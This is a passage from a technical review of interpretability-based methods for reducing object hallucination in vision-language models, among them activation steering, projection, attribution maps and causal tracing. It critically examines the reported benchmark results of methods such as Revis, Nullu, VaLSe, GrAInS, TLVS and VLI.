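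Revis steers at only one layer. To choose it, Revis compares hidden states from right and wrong answers to questions about objects, using 100 calibration images. It picks the deepest layer where states from wrong answers align less with the visual direction than those from right answers. As the model generates text, Revis steers only if the current state's alignment is low compared with that of correct answers. Removing this condition made LLaVA-1.5 repeat endlessly but made almost no difference on Qwen2.5-VL.

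Revis steers Qwen2.5-VL at layer 27, which gave a CHAIR-S of 25%, compared with 29–37% at layers 23 to 26. The model has 28 layers, so this is at or next to the end of the network. A fixed vector added so late mostly raises the logits of some words and lowers those of others, so Revis may work more like VCD than like steering in earlier layers. However, it needs no second pass and runs at almost the normal speed.

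Wu and colleagues report that CHAIR-S fell from 31% to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 54% to 30% on LLaVA-1.5. CHAIR-I on Qwen2.5-VL didn't improve (8.1% before, 8.2% after). Every CHAIR-S figure in the paper is a whole percentage, which suggests a test on 100 captions, so the gain on Qwen2.5-VL would be six captions. As the steering strength rose from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, CHAIR-S was 27, 26, 29, 25, 30 and 29. There is no clear trend, so the best setting may be partly due to chance. General skills held up better than with VTI, and MM-Vet rose from 70.2 to 72.2.

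On POPE, Revis raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL in all three settings. But half of the questions concern absent objects, so accuracy and recall together also give the share of absent objects to which the model wrongly said "yes":

| Setting | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Wrong "yes", before | Wrong "yes", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.3 | 91.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Popular | 88.2 | 90.3 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
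| Adversarial | 87.1 | 87.8 | 5.7 | 10.8 |

The model recognized more of the objects that were present, but it also reported absent ones about twice as often. This is the same shift towards "yes" that Yin and colleagues found with VCD. Higher accuracy on POPE therefore doesn't mean that Revis reduced object hallucination there.

### Projecting a direction out

Revis uses projection to clean up a steering direction, but a method can also project a direction out of the hidden state itself. For a direction *u* of length 1, the new state is

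$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Projecting out *u* = (0.8, 0.6) changes the state (3, 4) to (−0.84, 1.12), removing most of its length, but leaves (−3, 4) unchanged because it has no component along *u*. Adding a vector would shift both states equally. Projection suits cases where only some states have a harmful component. It has no strength setting, but the researcher must decide how many directions to remove, and removing them also discards any useful information along them.

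Nullu builds the projection into the model's weights. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, use images with one correct and one false description each. At each layer, they average the hidden states over the tokens of each description and subtract the average for the correct description from that for the false one. They stack these differences into a matrix and use singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, to find the *k* directions that explain most of it. If the columns of $V_k$ are these directions, the edited MLP weights are

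$$W' = (I - V_k V_k^{\top})\,W$$

Any part of the input that lies along the removed directions no longer affects the edited matrix's output. Because each layer adds its output to its input, the hidden state still contains those directions, and attention can still use them. The model runs at its usual speed after the edit.

Yang and colleagues edited layers 16 to 32 and removed four directions. With captions limited to 64 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on LLaVA-1.5, from 32.4% to 21.4% on MiniGPT-4 and from 22.9% to 15.6% on mPLUG-Owl2. They also checked LLaVA-1.5's captions for particular objects, some present in the image and some absent. The reported accuracy and precision imply that captions mentioned about 64% of the present objects before the edit and 63% after, so the improvement didn't come from mentioning fewer of them.

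The number of directions removed mattered more than the choice of layers. On LLaVA-1.5, removing two directions gave a CHAIR-S of 20.2%, almost the same as the unmodified model, while removing eight gave 17.8% and sixteen gave 17.2%. Editing only layers 31 and 32 still gave 16.4%.

Yang and colleagues argue that the removed directions represent the language prior. The directions decoded to words such as "background" and "middle", which the model also used often when describing noisy images. But these words are selected examples, and GPT-3.5 wrote the false descriptions, so the directions may partly reflect its tendencies.

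*When Language Overwrites Vision* looks for the language prior without any false captions. It runs PCA on the embeddings of ordinary caption text and finds that the top components are nearly the same across datasets. It then removes these components from the visual tokens:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big((v - m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

Here *m* is the average text embedding and $k_i$ is the *i*-th component. After this step, every visual token has the same value as the average text embedding along each removed component, so these components can no longer distinguish patches.

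After the components were removed, a simple classifier identified objects from the visual tokens more accurately. Removing components can't add information, so the removal presumably made the remaining information easier for the classifier to use. In photographs with a dining table but without the objects that usually go with one, the model wrongly reported those objects less than half as often on average.

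The study also compared the removal with VCD and VISTA on captions:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR-S | Qwen2.5-VL, recall | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.24 | 67.10 | 52.80 | 77.90 |
| VCD | 33.10 | 60.95 | 51.60 | 77.44 |
| VISTA | 33.00 | 60.49 | 46.40 | 75.74 |
| Language components removed | 29.80 | 67.48 | 45.60 | 75.11 |

Removing the language components gave the lowest CHAIR-S on Qwen2.5-VL without reducing recall. On LLaVA-1.5, it did only slightly better than VISTA, and recall fell by 2.8 points. VISTA reduced CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 by 12% in this comparison and by 56% in its own paper. A lower steering strength could explain much of that difference, so it is hard to rank the methods by their published scores.

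The same projection can also be part of training. Fine-tuning only the connector of LLaVA-1.5 on TextCaps, a set of captions for images that contain text, gave a CLAIR score of 60.3 for caption quality. Removing the top two language components during fine-tuning raised the score to 63.8, with the same data and number of training steps. CLAIR uses a language model to compare each caption with reference captions, so it measures overall agreement and not hallucination alone.

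## Using attribution to choose what, where and when to steer

None of these steering methods checks which part of the kitchen photograph led the model to write "knife". Even VTI, which hides parts of its example images, picks those parts at random.

Attribution can make steering more specific. VaLSe and GrAInS use it once, on example inputs, to build a steering direction, which they apply to every new image. TLVS also measures how much each new word depends on the image and varies the steering strength accordingly. Vision-Language Introspection makes a new attribution map and steering direction for each image while the model is answering.

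### VaLSe: masking what scores low

VaLSe makes its maps by propagating relevance through the attention layers, then uses them to mask images. Chen and colleagues have the model describe each of 200 COCO training images in up to 64 tokens. They keep the tokens whose log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, which is 3 for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL and 1.8 for MiniGPT-4. For each remaining token, they draw a map and replace the lowest-scoring patches with the image's average value. In the kitchen caption, "oranges" would pass the threshold but "knife" would not, so the masked photograph would show little besides the bowl.

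The model then processes the masked and the original photograph, each with the same caption, and VaLSe records the MLP output at the last token. At each layer, it stacks the outputs for the masked images into a matrix $X_l^+$ and those for the originals into $X_l^-$, and decomposes the difference:

$$E_l = X_l^+ - X_l^- = U_l \Sigma_l V_l^\top, \qquad x_l \leftarrow x_l + \beta\, v_l$$

The steering direction $v_l$ is the top singular vector, the first column of $V_l$. It represents the main change in the model's activations when the background disappears. During generation, VaLSe adds $v_l$ to the MLP output $x_l$ with strength β, which is 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5's captions and between 0.2 and 0.5 in the other experiments.

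The original photograph serves as the bad example even when its caption is correct, so the direction represents less background rather than fewer errors. A hallucinated word can also shape the mask. If a spoon in the photograph made the incorrect word "knife" 30 times as likely, that word would pass the threshold and the mask would preserve the spoon.

The masking rule is unclear. Chen and colleagues set the masked share to 90% but also describe masking every patch that scores below the map's average. Their formula multiplies the masks of all selected words, so a patch stays visible only if every mask keeps it. If each word's mask hides 90% of the patches, the masks for a caption about a bowl on the left and an oven on the right could together hide the whole image. Elsewhere they refer to a combined map, so the software may not follow this formula.

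VaLSe improved most scores on both of these models:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 with VaLSe | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2-VL with VaLSe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-S, up to 512 tokens | 47.8 | 36.2 | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| CHAIR-I, up to 512 tokens | 13.4 | 10.0 | 8.71 | 8.66 |
| AMBER Hal | 32.5 | 28.0 | 58.3 | 49.1 |
| AMBER Cover | 50.6 | 51.2 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| POPE accuracy | 81.4 | 82.7 | 84.4 | 86.3 |
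| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 60.4 | 56.3 | 38.5 | 32.3 |

Coverage hardly changed, so the model didn't just name fewer objects. The MMHal-Bench gains amount to four questions on LLaVA-1.5 and six on Qwen2-VL.

With captions of up to 64 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 20.4% to 16.7% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 32.4% to 27.7% on MiniGPT-4. Nullu, which several of the same researchers developed, uses no maps and cut the same baseline scores further, to 15.2% and 21.4%, so gains of this size don't require attribution.

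### GrAInS: comparing a preferred and a rejected answer

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use integrated gradients to find the input tokens that favour a good answer over a bad one. Their method, GrAInS, needs examples with a preferred answer $y_{\text{pos}}$ and a rejected answer $y_{\text{neg}}$. It attributes the difference between their log-probabilities:

$$f(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x)$$

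Suppose the preferred caption ends in "spoon" and the rejected one in "knife", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.21 and 0.42 after the same text. Then *f* is log 0.5, about −0.69. A visual token over the bowl of the spoon might have a positive score because it pushes the model towards "spoon", while one over the shiny handle might have a negative score. The method also scores words in the request, so it can detect errors that start in the text.

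GrAInS takes the 20 tokens with the highest positive scores and the 20 with the most negative scores. It replaces each group with a neutral baseline in turn and measures how the hidden state at the last token changes:

$$\delta_l^{+} = h_l(x) - h_l(x_{\setminus +}), \qquad \delta_l^{-} = h_l(x) - h_l(x_{\setminus -}), \qquad v_l = \text{PCA}_1\{\delta_l^{+}\} - \text{PCA}_1\{\delta_l^{-}\}$$

Here $x_{\setminus +}$ is the input without the positive group, and $x_{\setminus -}$ is the input without the negative group. $\text{PCA}_1$ is the first principal component over all examples. The resulting vector should point towards what the helpful tokens contribute and away from what the harmful ones contribute. During generation, GrAInS adds $v_l$ at every layer and position, then rescales the hidden state to its original norm.

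The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so subtracting one component from another can give the wrong steering direction. If the two components are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction is (1, −1). If the software returns the first one as (−1, 0), the direction becomes (−1, −1) and steers away from the helpful contribution as well. The formulas include no rule for choosing the signs. Nguyen and colleagues also describe $v_l$ as running from desirable to undesirable behaviour, the opposite of what the formula implies.

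The attribution is rough because it approximates the integral with five steps, or ten for Gemma 3, whereas the usual guidance is 20 to 300. Using fewer steps keeps computation low, and building a direction from 50 examples with images took about five minutes on one GPU.

On MMHal-Bench, the percentages of answers with a hallucination were:

| Method | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
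| Unmodified | 62.4 | 52.3 | 46.8 |
| LoRA | 56.5 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| VTI | 58.7 | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| GrAInS | 51.4 | 47.3 | 44.2 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights. It did slightly better than GrAInS on Qwen2.5-VL, even though Nguyen and colleagues trained it for only ten iterations. GrAInS's improvement on the 96 questions is about 11 more correct answers on LLaVA-1.6, five on Qwen2.5-VL and two or three on Gemma 3.

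It is also unclear whether the test questions helped build the direction. Nguyen and colleagues write that they took 50 steering examples "from each dataset". If that includes MMHal-Bench, more than half of the benchmark's questions helped build the direction it was then used to test. Their appendix instead refers to VTI's protocol, with 50 examples for steering and a test on the benchmark itself. The 50 examples may have come from elsewhere, since VTI builds its directions from captioned example images and MMHal-Bench supplies a correct answer for each question but no rejected one. The GrAInS results on this benchmark need to be repeated with steering examples that are clearly separate from the test questions.

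The split is clearer on SPA-VL, a set of image questions about safety, where the researchers took the 50 examples from the validation set and tested on others. The score is the share of questions for which *f* is positive, meaning that the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. GrAInS raised it from 40.2% to 48.4% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 53.2% to 58.9% on Qwen2.5-VL. The test therefore closely matches the quantity that the method attributes. Because the score only compares two fixed answers, it doesn't show whether the model would write either of them.

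### TLVS: varying the strength word by word

In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask how many words in an answer depend on the image. They computed each token's log-likelihood ratio on AMBER and found that most ratios were close to zero, while a few tokens accounted for a large share of the total. They conclude that steering should concentrate on those tokens, and they call their method Token-Level Visual-Sensitivity Steering (TLVS).

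They also argue that averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal. Suppose only five tokens in a 100-token answer carry the visual signal, and all 100 are equally noisy. The average over all 100 has one-twentieth the signal of the average over those five. Scaling it up to compensate gives an estimate with 20 times the squared error. The argument applies to methods that average over whole answers. It doesn't apply to VISTA, which Zhang and colleagues also criticize on these grounds, because VISTA compares hidden states only at the last token of the prompt.

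The cutoffs used to build the direction fit poorly with the claim that most tokens barely depend on the image. TLVS takes the 5% of tokens whose ratios are furthest from zero and the 5% whose ratios are closest to it. On LLaVA-1.5, the second group includes ratios of up to 0.435. If that group really is the closest 5%, the image changed the probability of each of the other 95% of tokens by a factor of more than 1.5. The cutoffs come from a different dataset, which may explain part of the mismatch.

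For each example, TLVS rescales all hidden states to length 1 and subtracts the mean state of the insensitive tokens from that of the sensitive ones:

$$d_l = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^+|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}^+}\tilde h_{l,t} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^-|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}^-}\tilde h_{l,t}$$

The initial direction is the first principal component of these differences. Both groups come from the same answer to the same photograph, so the comparison is between words such as "oranges" and words such as "of". The direction may therefore partly encode the difference between nouns and function words. A classifier trained on 50 examples separated the two groups with an AUROC of 96%, a score that would be easy to reach if the classifier only had to distinguish types of word.

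A second step trains the direction, but not the model's weights, on RLHF-V, a dataset of model answers in which people corrected hallucinated passages. Training raises the probability of the corrected answers and penalizes large changes to the model's predictions or to the direction. The corrections add human knowledge of what is in the image, which attribution doesn't provide.

At each word, TLVS then compares the model's predictions with the image, $P_t^I$, and without it, $P_t^{\varnothing}$. It converts the difference into a steering strength:

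$$\text{VS}_t = \text{KL}\big(P_t^I \,\|\, P_t^{\varnothing}\big), \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{VS}_t - 0.0913}{0.293} - 2.25\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The constants 0.0913 and 0.293 are the average and standard deviation of $\text{VS}_t$ on calibration data. Another rule lowers the steering strength when the model is confident.

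In the kitchen example, TLVS would steer strongly at the correct word, "oranges", and hardly at all at the wrong one, "knife". "Oranges" had a probability of 0.60 with the photograph and 0.02 without it. If all other words count as one group, the divergence is about 1.68 and the steering strength is 1.44. For "knife", with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.35, the divergence is about 0.01 and the strength is 0.11. Like the log-likelihood ratio, the divergence misses errors that come purely from the language prior.

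Zhang and colleagues report the opposite pattern on average, with stronger steering for hallucinated object words than for correct ones. Many of these errors may have come from misreading the image. But Zhang and colleagues labelled the words in the steered captions, so strong steering could also have caused some of the errors.

An ablation on AMBER separates the steps:

| Version | LLaVA-1.5, Hal | LLaVA-1.5, Cover | Qwen2.5-VL, Hal | Qwen2.5-VL, Cover |
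|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.4 | 50.3 | 29.0 | 51.6 |
| Initial direction, fixed strength | 35.9 | 45.4 | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Trained direction, fixed strength | 28.1 | 44.5 | 20.0 | 48.9 |
| Trained direction, varying strength | 19.7 | 51.8 | 16.7 | 51.2 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the direction built from attribution alone lowered Hal by only half a point and reduced coverage by almost five points. Training on human corrections helped much more. Varying the steering strength then lowered Hal by another 8.4 points and restored the lost coverage, so the evidence is better for choosing when to steer than for the initial direction.

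TLVS also reduced CHAIR-S on COCO captions from 46.0% to 31.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and raised recall from 78.9% to 82.2%. On Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR-S fell from 24.0% to 12.0%, but recall also fell, from 86.7% to 83.9%. The second pass, which omits the image, increases the time per word from 31 to 64 milliseconds.

### Vision-Language Introspection: a new direction for each image

VLI, the method in *Vision-Language Introspection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), computes both the map and the steering direction separately for each image. It also starts by comparing predictions with and without the image, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, and intervenes when the value exceeds 0.1. In the kitchen example, the value is about 0.23 for "oranges" and 0.003 for "knife", so VLI would also leave "knife", the wrong word, unchanged. In nine examples that Liu and colleagues analyse,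 the divergence peaks at the colours and numbers that answer the question. It identifies words that depend on the image, whether or not they are wrong.

VLI next picks the word whose log-probability rises most when the model receives the image. VLI calls this word the most suspicious token, although it is the word that the image supports most. If the image raised the probability of "spoon" from 0.05 to 0.20 and that of "knife" from 0.35 to 0.42, VLI would pick "spoon".

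The map adds up the attention from 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads. Liu and colleagues used annotated images to find the heads that placed the most attention inside the correct regions, so the method needs labelled data but no training. Because the map uses raw attention, the choice between "spoon" and "knife" may not affect it.

VLI keeps the smallest set of patches that together hold 40% of the attention. If the top three patches hold 25%, 20% and 10%, it keeps the first two. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of pictures, then makes two new images. The anchor-only image preserves the chosen region and replaces everything else, while the context-only image does the reverse. The vision-language model processes both, and VLI adds the difference between their hidden states at every layer:

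$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha\big(h_l^{\text{anchor}} - h_l^{\text{context}}\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

To justify this rule, Liu and colleagues treat a hidden state as the sum of an object part, a context part and a language part. The language part appears in both new states and cancels out. With α = 0.5, steering multiplies the object part by 1.5 and the context part by 0.5, which triples the ratio of object to context. The calculation assumes that the map is right and that the parts simply add. If the map marks a spoon handle that the model takes for a knife, steering strengthens the misreading.

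A final step flattens the word probabilities when the image matters a lot overall but the chosen region doesn't. It divides all logits by the same number, between 1 and 2, which never changes the top-ranked word. Liu and colleagues state that they always choose the most likely word, so this step should have no effect on the answers. Yet removing it raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 45.6% to 47.1%, a difference of one or two questions that could be explained by variation in GPT-4's scoring.

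VLI lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 58.3% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5, a difference of about 12 questions, and from 40.6% to 34.4% for Qwen3-VL, a difference of six. VTI reached 51.0% and 36.5% on the same two models. On the COCO version of POPE, VLI raised accuracy from 83.8% to 89.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 91.1% to 92.6% for Qwen3-VL. Liu and colleagues report no caption benchmark, so these results don't show whether VLI makes a model leave out objects in long descriptions.

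Running the extra images one after another raised the time per word from 45 to 216 milliseconds. Processing them together reduced it to 95 milliseconds but needed more memory.

### BRACS: steering when image attention is low

BRACS uses the opposite trigger, steering when its image-attention score falls below a threshold τ. The score $h_l$ is linear in the hidden state $x_t$, so Jana and colleagues can calculate the smallest change that brings it back to the threshold:

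$$\theta^* = \frac{\max(\tau - h_l(x_t),\, 0)}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\; g$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the score. If *g* = (1, 2), the score is −7 and τ is −5, the change is (2/5) × (1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8), which raises the score by exactly 2. States already above the threshold do not change.

BRACS adds this change at layers 12 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5. When the model chose the most likely word at each step, CHAIR-S fell from 47.8% to 40.0% and recall from 78.9% to 77.3%. The model ran at 80% of its normal speed. On POPE's adversarial questions, the steering stayed off at only about 16% of the layers, so it is less selective than it sounds. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that BRACS also can't direct attention to a particular region, because the score covers the whole image.

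### Does the map do the work?

A method that uses a map may succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the map. Hiding any part of an image changes the hidden states, and adding almost any vector can make a model more cautious. Testing the map's contribution requires keeping everything else the same and replacing the map with a random one. The closest available comparisons are:

| Method and measure | Unmodified | Comparison | Full method |
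|---|---|---|---|
| VaLSe, CHAIR-S (lower is better) | 20.2 | 17.2, random patches masked | 15.4 |
| GrAInS, accuracy on text tasks (higher is better) | 50.1 | 52.8, random tokens removed | 59.8 |
| TLVS, AMBER Hal (lower is better) | 36.4 | 28.1, fixed strength | 19.7 |
| VLI, MMHal-Bench rate (lower is better) | 58.3 | 52.1, attention from all heads | 45.6 |

VaLSe tests most directly whether attribution maps improve steering. On LLaVA-1.5, random masking produced 3.0 points of the 4.8-point improvement, and the maps added the other 1.8, or nine captions out of 500. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, scores varied by about 2 to 3 points between three random samples of 500 images, so the maps' contribution is no larger than normal sampling variation.

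That spread may exaggerate the uncertainty, though. Some samples contain harder images, which would affect both versions equally if they described the same photographs. Map-guided masking also did better by 1.2 to 1.8 points at each of the four masking shares that Chen and colleagues tried, so the maps probably help a little. But they chose the masking share and the threshold by CHAIR scores, which favours the final settings. At the chosen share, CHAIR-I was almost the same with random masking (5.3%) as with the maps (5.2%).

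Scattered random patches are also an easy control to beat. A stricter control would apply each map's mask to a different photograph, which would keep the shape and size of the visible area but break its link to the content. If the swapped masks worked equally well, VaLSe would need only a compact visible area, whether or not it matched the content.

The type of fill mattered more than the maps did. With captions of up to 512 tokens, filling the masked area with noise gave a CHAIR-S of 48.4%, slightly worse than the unmodified model's 47.8%. Blurring the area gave 35.8%, and filling it with the average value gave 36.2%. A direction built from the right regions can still fail if the masked image looks too unnatural.

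Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't settle the question either. They approximate how the output *f* changes when a noise image replaces the photograph and the attention weights go from *A* to $\tilde A$:

$$f(A) - f(\tilde A) \approx \sum \frac{\partial f}{\partial A} \odot (A - \tilde A)$$

VaLSe's maps correspond to setting $\tilde A$ to zero, which softmax cannot produce. A noise image is more likely to spread attention evenly. Suppose a head gives the bowl a weight of 0.8 and the wall 0.2, with gradients of 3 and 2. With $\tilde A$ at zero, the bowl contributes 2.4 and the wall 0.4, totaling 2.8. With $\tilde A$ at 0.5 for both, the bowl contributes 0.9 and the wall −0.6, totaling 0.3.

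The assumption makes the photograph's effect look nine times as large and wrongly credits the wall. It can also change the ranking. If the gradients were 1 for the bowl and 5 for the wall, the wall would rank first when $\tilde A$ is zero (1.0 against 0.8) and last with even weights (−1.5 against 0.3).

Chen and colleagues infer from the same equation that VaLSe corrects hidden states much as VCD corrects output probabilities. However, VaLSe derives its steering direction from masked and original photographs, without a noise image. VCD also barely changed LLaVA-1.5's score in their experiment (20.3% compared with 20.4%), so a resemblance to VCD wouldn't explain VaLSe's gains.

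GrAInS has the largest gap between random and attributed tokens, but Nguyen and colleagues ran this control on Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, with questions about truthfulness, toxic language and faithfulness to a given text. Random tokens gave 2.7 of the 9.7 points gained with attributed tokens. Part of the 2.7 points may be an artefact, because the unmodified model's score for toxic language is 48.1% in this comparison and 51.2% in the main results. With the higher figure, random tokens add only 1.7 points.

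The control also removes more than the location of the evidence. GrAInS subtracts one group's direction from the other's, so if both groups are random, the result should be mostly noise. The attributed version uses the preferred and rejected answers to assign tokens to the groups. The experiment shows that this information helps with text, but not that finding the right image regions reduces hallucination.

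The closest evidence with images comes from SPA-VL, where Nguyen and colleagues chose which tokens to steer from only the visual tokens or only the text tokens. On LLaVA-1.6, steering visual tokens alone raised the score by 6.2 points, text tokens alone by 4.1 and both together by 8.1. On Qwen2.5-VL, the gains were 3.1, 3.2 and 5.7 points. Steering text tokens alone, which needs no map of the image, therefore gives much of the benefit.

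Zhang and colleagues did not test TLVS with random tokens or shuffled strengths. Their ablation compares a varying strength with a fixed one, but varying the strength also leaves most words almost unsteered, so the improvement in coverage could come from weaker steering overall rather than from steering at the right words. A fair test would shuffle the strengths among the words of each caption. To test the steering direction, it would also contrast random groups of tokens, and nouns with function words, because word type alone might produce much the same vector.

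VLI has no random-region test either. The closest comparison replaces the 64 selected heads with an average over all heads, which gives a poorer map. With that map, the hallucination rate on LLaVA-1.5 still fell from 58.3% to 52.1%, almost half of the full improvement, and Qwen3-VL kept about 43% of its own improvement. A better map therefore seems to help, although the differences are about six questions on LLaVA-1.5 and three or four on Qwen3-VL. Even the poorer map contains some information about the image. Moving the chosen region elsewhere in the photograph, without changing its shape or size, would show how much of the gain from the poorer map depends on location.

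## Changing attention heads and pathways

Adding a direction changes the hidden state as a whole, whichever part of the model caused the error. A researcher can instead find the attention heads and MLPs that carry image information or the language prior, then strengthen or weaken them. In the kitchen example, they could halve the output of components that raise the probability of "knife" or amplify those that carry information from the photograph.

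### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, or activation patching, finds such components by experiment. Suppose a user asks whether the photograph shows a bowl. In a clean run, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, and the researcher saves its activations. In a corrupted run, noise covers the photograph and the probability falls to 0.30. A third run uses the noisy photograph but restores one saved activation, such as the attention output for the last token at layer 15. If the probability rises to 0.54, the recovery rate is

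$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.54 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.40$$

This component alone recovers 40% of the lost probability. Recovery rates aren't additive, because two components may carry the same information. Each might recover 40% alone, but both together might recover only 45%.

A classifier trained on hidden states can show that they contain information about the bowl. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) points out that this doesn't establish whether the model uses the information. Patching does test this, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that it is computationally demanding because every layer and position needs its own forward pass.

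The choice of corruption also affects which components are found. Adding noise to the image reveals components that carry visual information. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) instead keeps the image fixed and changes the prompt, which reveals components that determine whether the answer follows the image or prior knowledge.

### Tracing objects and reinforcing the middle layers

In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) traced how LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat process questions about objects in 500 COCO photographs. They restored attention outputs, MLP outputs or hidden states at each of 32 layers for each of seven groups of tokens, which required 672 patched runs per question.

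Attention at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers, where the model seems to gather information for the answer. The effect of the MLPs shifted with depth from the visual tokens covering the object to the object's name in the question, and then to the last token.

Their method, Intermediate Representation Injection (IRI), copies the last token's outputs from the three layers with the highest recovery rates into later layers. For attention, the new output at layer *l* is

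$$\tilde a_l = a_l + \lambda \sum_{k<l} RR_k\, a_k$$

where *k* runs over the chosen source layers and λ sets the strength. IRI then rescales the result to its original length and does the same for the MLPs. What it adds comes from the current image and question, so it needs no fixed steering direction.

On LLaVA-1.5, IRI reduced CHAIR-S from 52.8% to 34.6%, while recall rose from 77.3% to 78.2%. VTI reached 36.9% in the same test. On POPE's adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that wrong "yes" answers fell from about 15% to 9% and that the share of present objects the model recognized rose from 73% to 79%. The baseline may be weak, however, because the unmodified model averaged 81.4% across POPE's three settings, compared with 85.6% in Wu and colleagues' test.

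IRI also lowered CHAIR-S on two newer models, from 24.8% to 14.2% on Qwen2-VL and from 37.2% to 30.7% on InternVL2, but Li and colleagues don't report recall for either. POPE accuracy rose by only 0.6 and 1.0 points, respectively.

The ablations support the focus on the middle layers more than they support the detailed tracing. Accuracy on the adversarial questions was 78.5% when IRI used only the first ten layers and 80.4% when it used only the last ten. But accuracy was still 84.4% when IRI didn't use the recovery rates as weights, and 84.5% when it injected whole hidden states instead of attention and MLP outputs.

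### Hallucination circuits

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) searched five models for the components behind wrong answers. For 1,000 adversarial POPE questions per model, they added noise to the visual tokens, restored one attention or MLP output at a time, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose relative to the wrong one's.

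Liu and colleagues define the grounding pathway as the components that favoured the correct answer more when the model had originally been right. Components with the opposite pattern form the hallucination pathway. The two pathways together contained between 26 and 48 components in each model.

The name "hallucination pathway" is questionable. In a follow-up on 400 questions, restoring that pathway's components in cases where the models had hallucinated moved four of the five models slightly towards the correct answer, on average. Restoring grounding components in those cases favoured the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the grounding components had come to carry the error. However, some reversal is unavoidable because the restored activations come from a run that ended in the wrong answer.

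Weakening the components is therefore a more important test. Liu and colleagues multiplied the hallucination pathway's outputs by 0.25 or 0.5, with these results in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Wrong "yes", before | Wrong "yes", after | Present objects recognized, before | Present objects recognized, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 88.2 | 87.2 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 85 | 78 |
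| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 88.5 | 88.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 82 | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 84.8 | 84.6 | 18.4 | 4.4 | 88 | 74 |
| InternVL3 8B | 88.4 | 86.4 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 92 | 78 |
| InternVL3 14B | 88.0 | 87.8 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 92 | 85 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others. Wrong "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76% with little loss of accuracy, but every model also missed more real objects. Llama-3.2's share of "yes" answers fell from 53% to 39%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from a shift towards "no", whereas Revis shifted Qwen2.5-VL towards "yes". The choice of components still mattered, because weakening the same number of random components raised the rate of wrong "yes" answers in all three models tested.

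Some of these results may also include questions used to choose the settings. Liu and colleagues report setting aside 100 of their 500 questions for tuning and testing on the other 400, but no whole number of correct answers out of 400 gives an accuracy of 84.6%. That figure fits 423 correct answers out of all 500.

On AMBER, without further tuning, the intervention reduced wrong answers about existence by 10% to 42% in four of the five models. Errors about relations fell by 36% to 47% in three models, but by only 6% in LLaVA-1.6 and not at all in InternVL3 14B. Errors about attributes fell clearly only in Llama-3.2 (23%) and InternVL3 8B (17%). The correct answer to every AMBER question in this test was "no", so a model that answered "no" more often would also appear to improve.

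The circuits don't transfer between models. Hallucination components tended to lie in early layers and near the end of the network, but their exact locations differed even between the two sizes of InternVL3. LLaVA-1.6 had 30 hallucination components, and halving all their outputs cut accuracy by nine points. Its result in the table comes from weakening only the ten strongest.

### Methods that select tokens and heads by attention

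Several methods use attention weights to choose their targets, without patching. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents VisFlow, which increases the text's attention to visual tokens that receive a lot of attention from other visual tokens. It also reduces attention in heads that focus on earlier text or the system prompt (the standing instructions before the image).

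With LLaVA-1.5 captions of up to 64 tokens, VisFlow lowered CHAIR-S from 20% to 15% and raised recall from 59.1% to 63.1%. On MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, which compress their visual tokens, VisFlow changed only the attention heads. CHAIR-S fell by seven points on both, and recall fell by 1.4 points. VisFlow treats attention sinks differently by benchmark, multiplying attention to them by 0.4 for captions but by 20 for POPE, so the results don't support one account of what sinks do.

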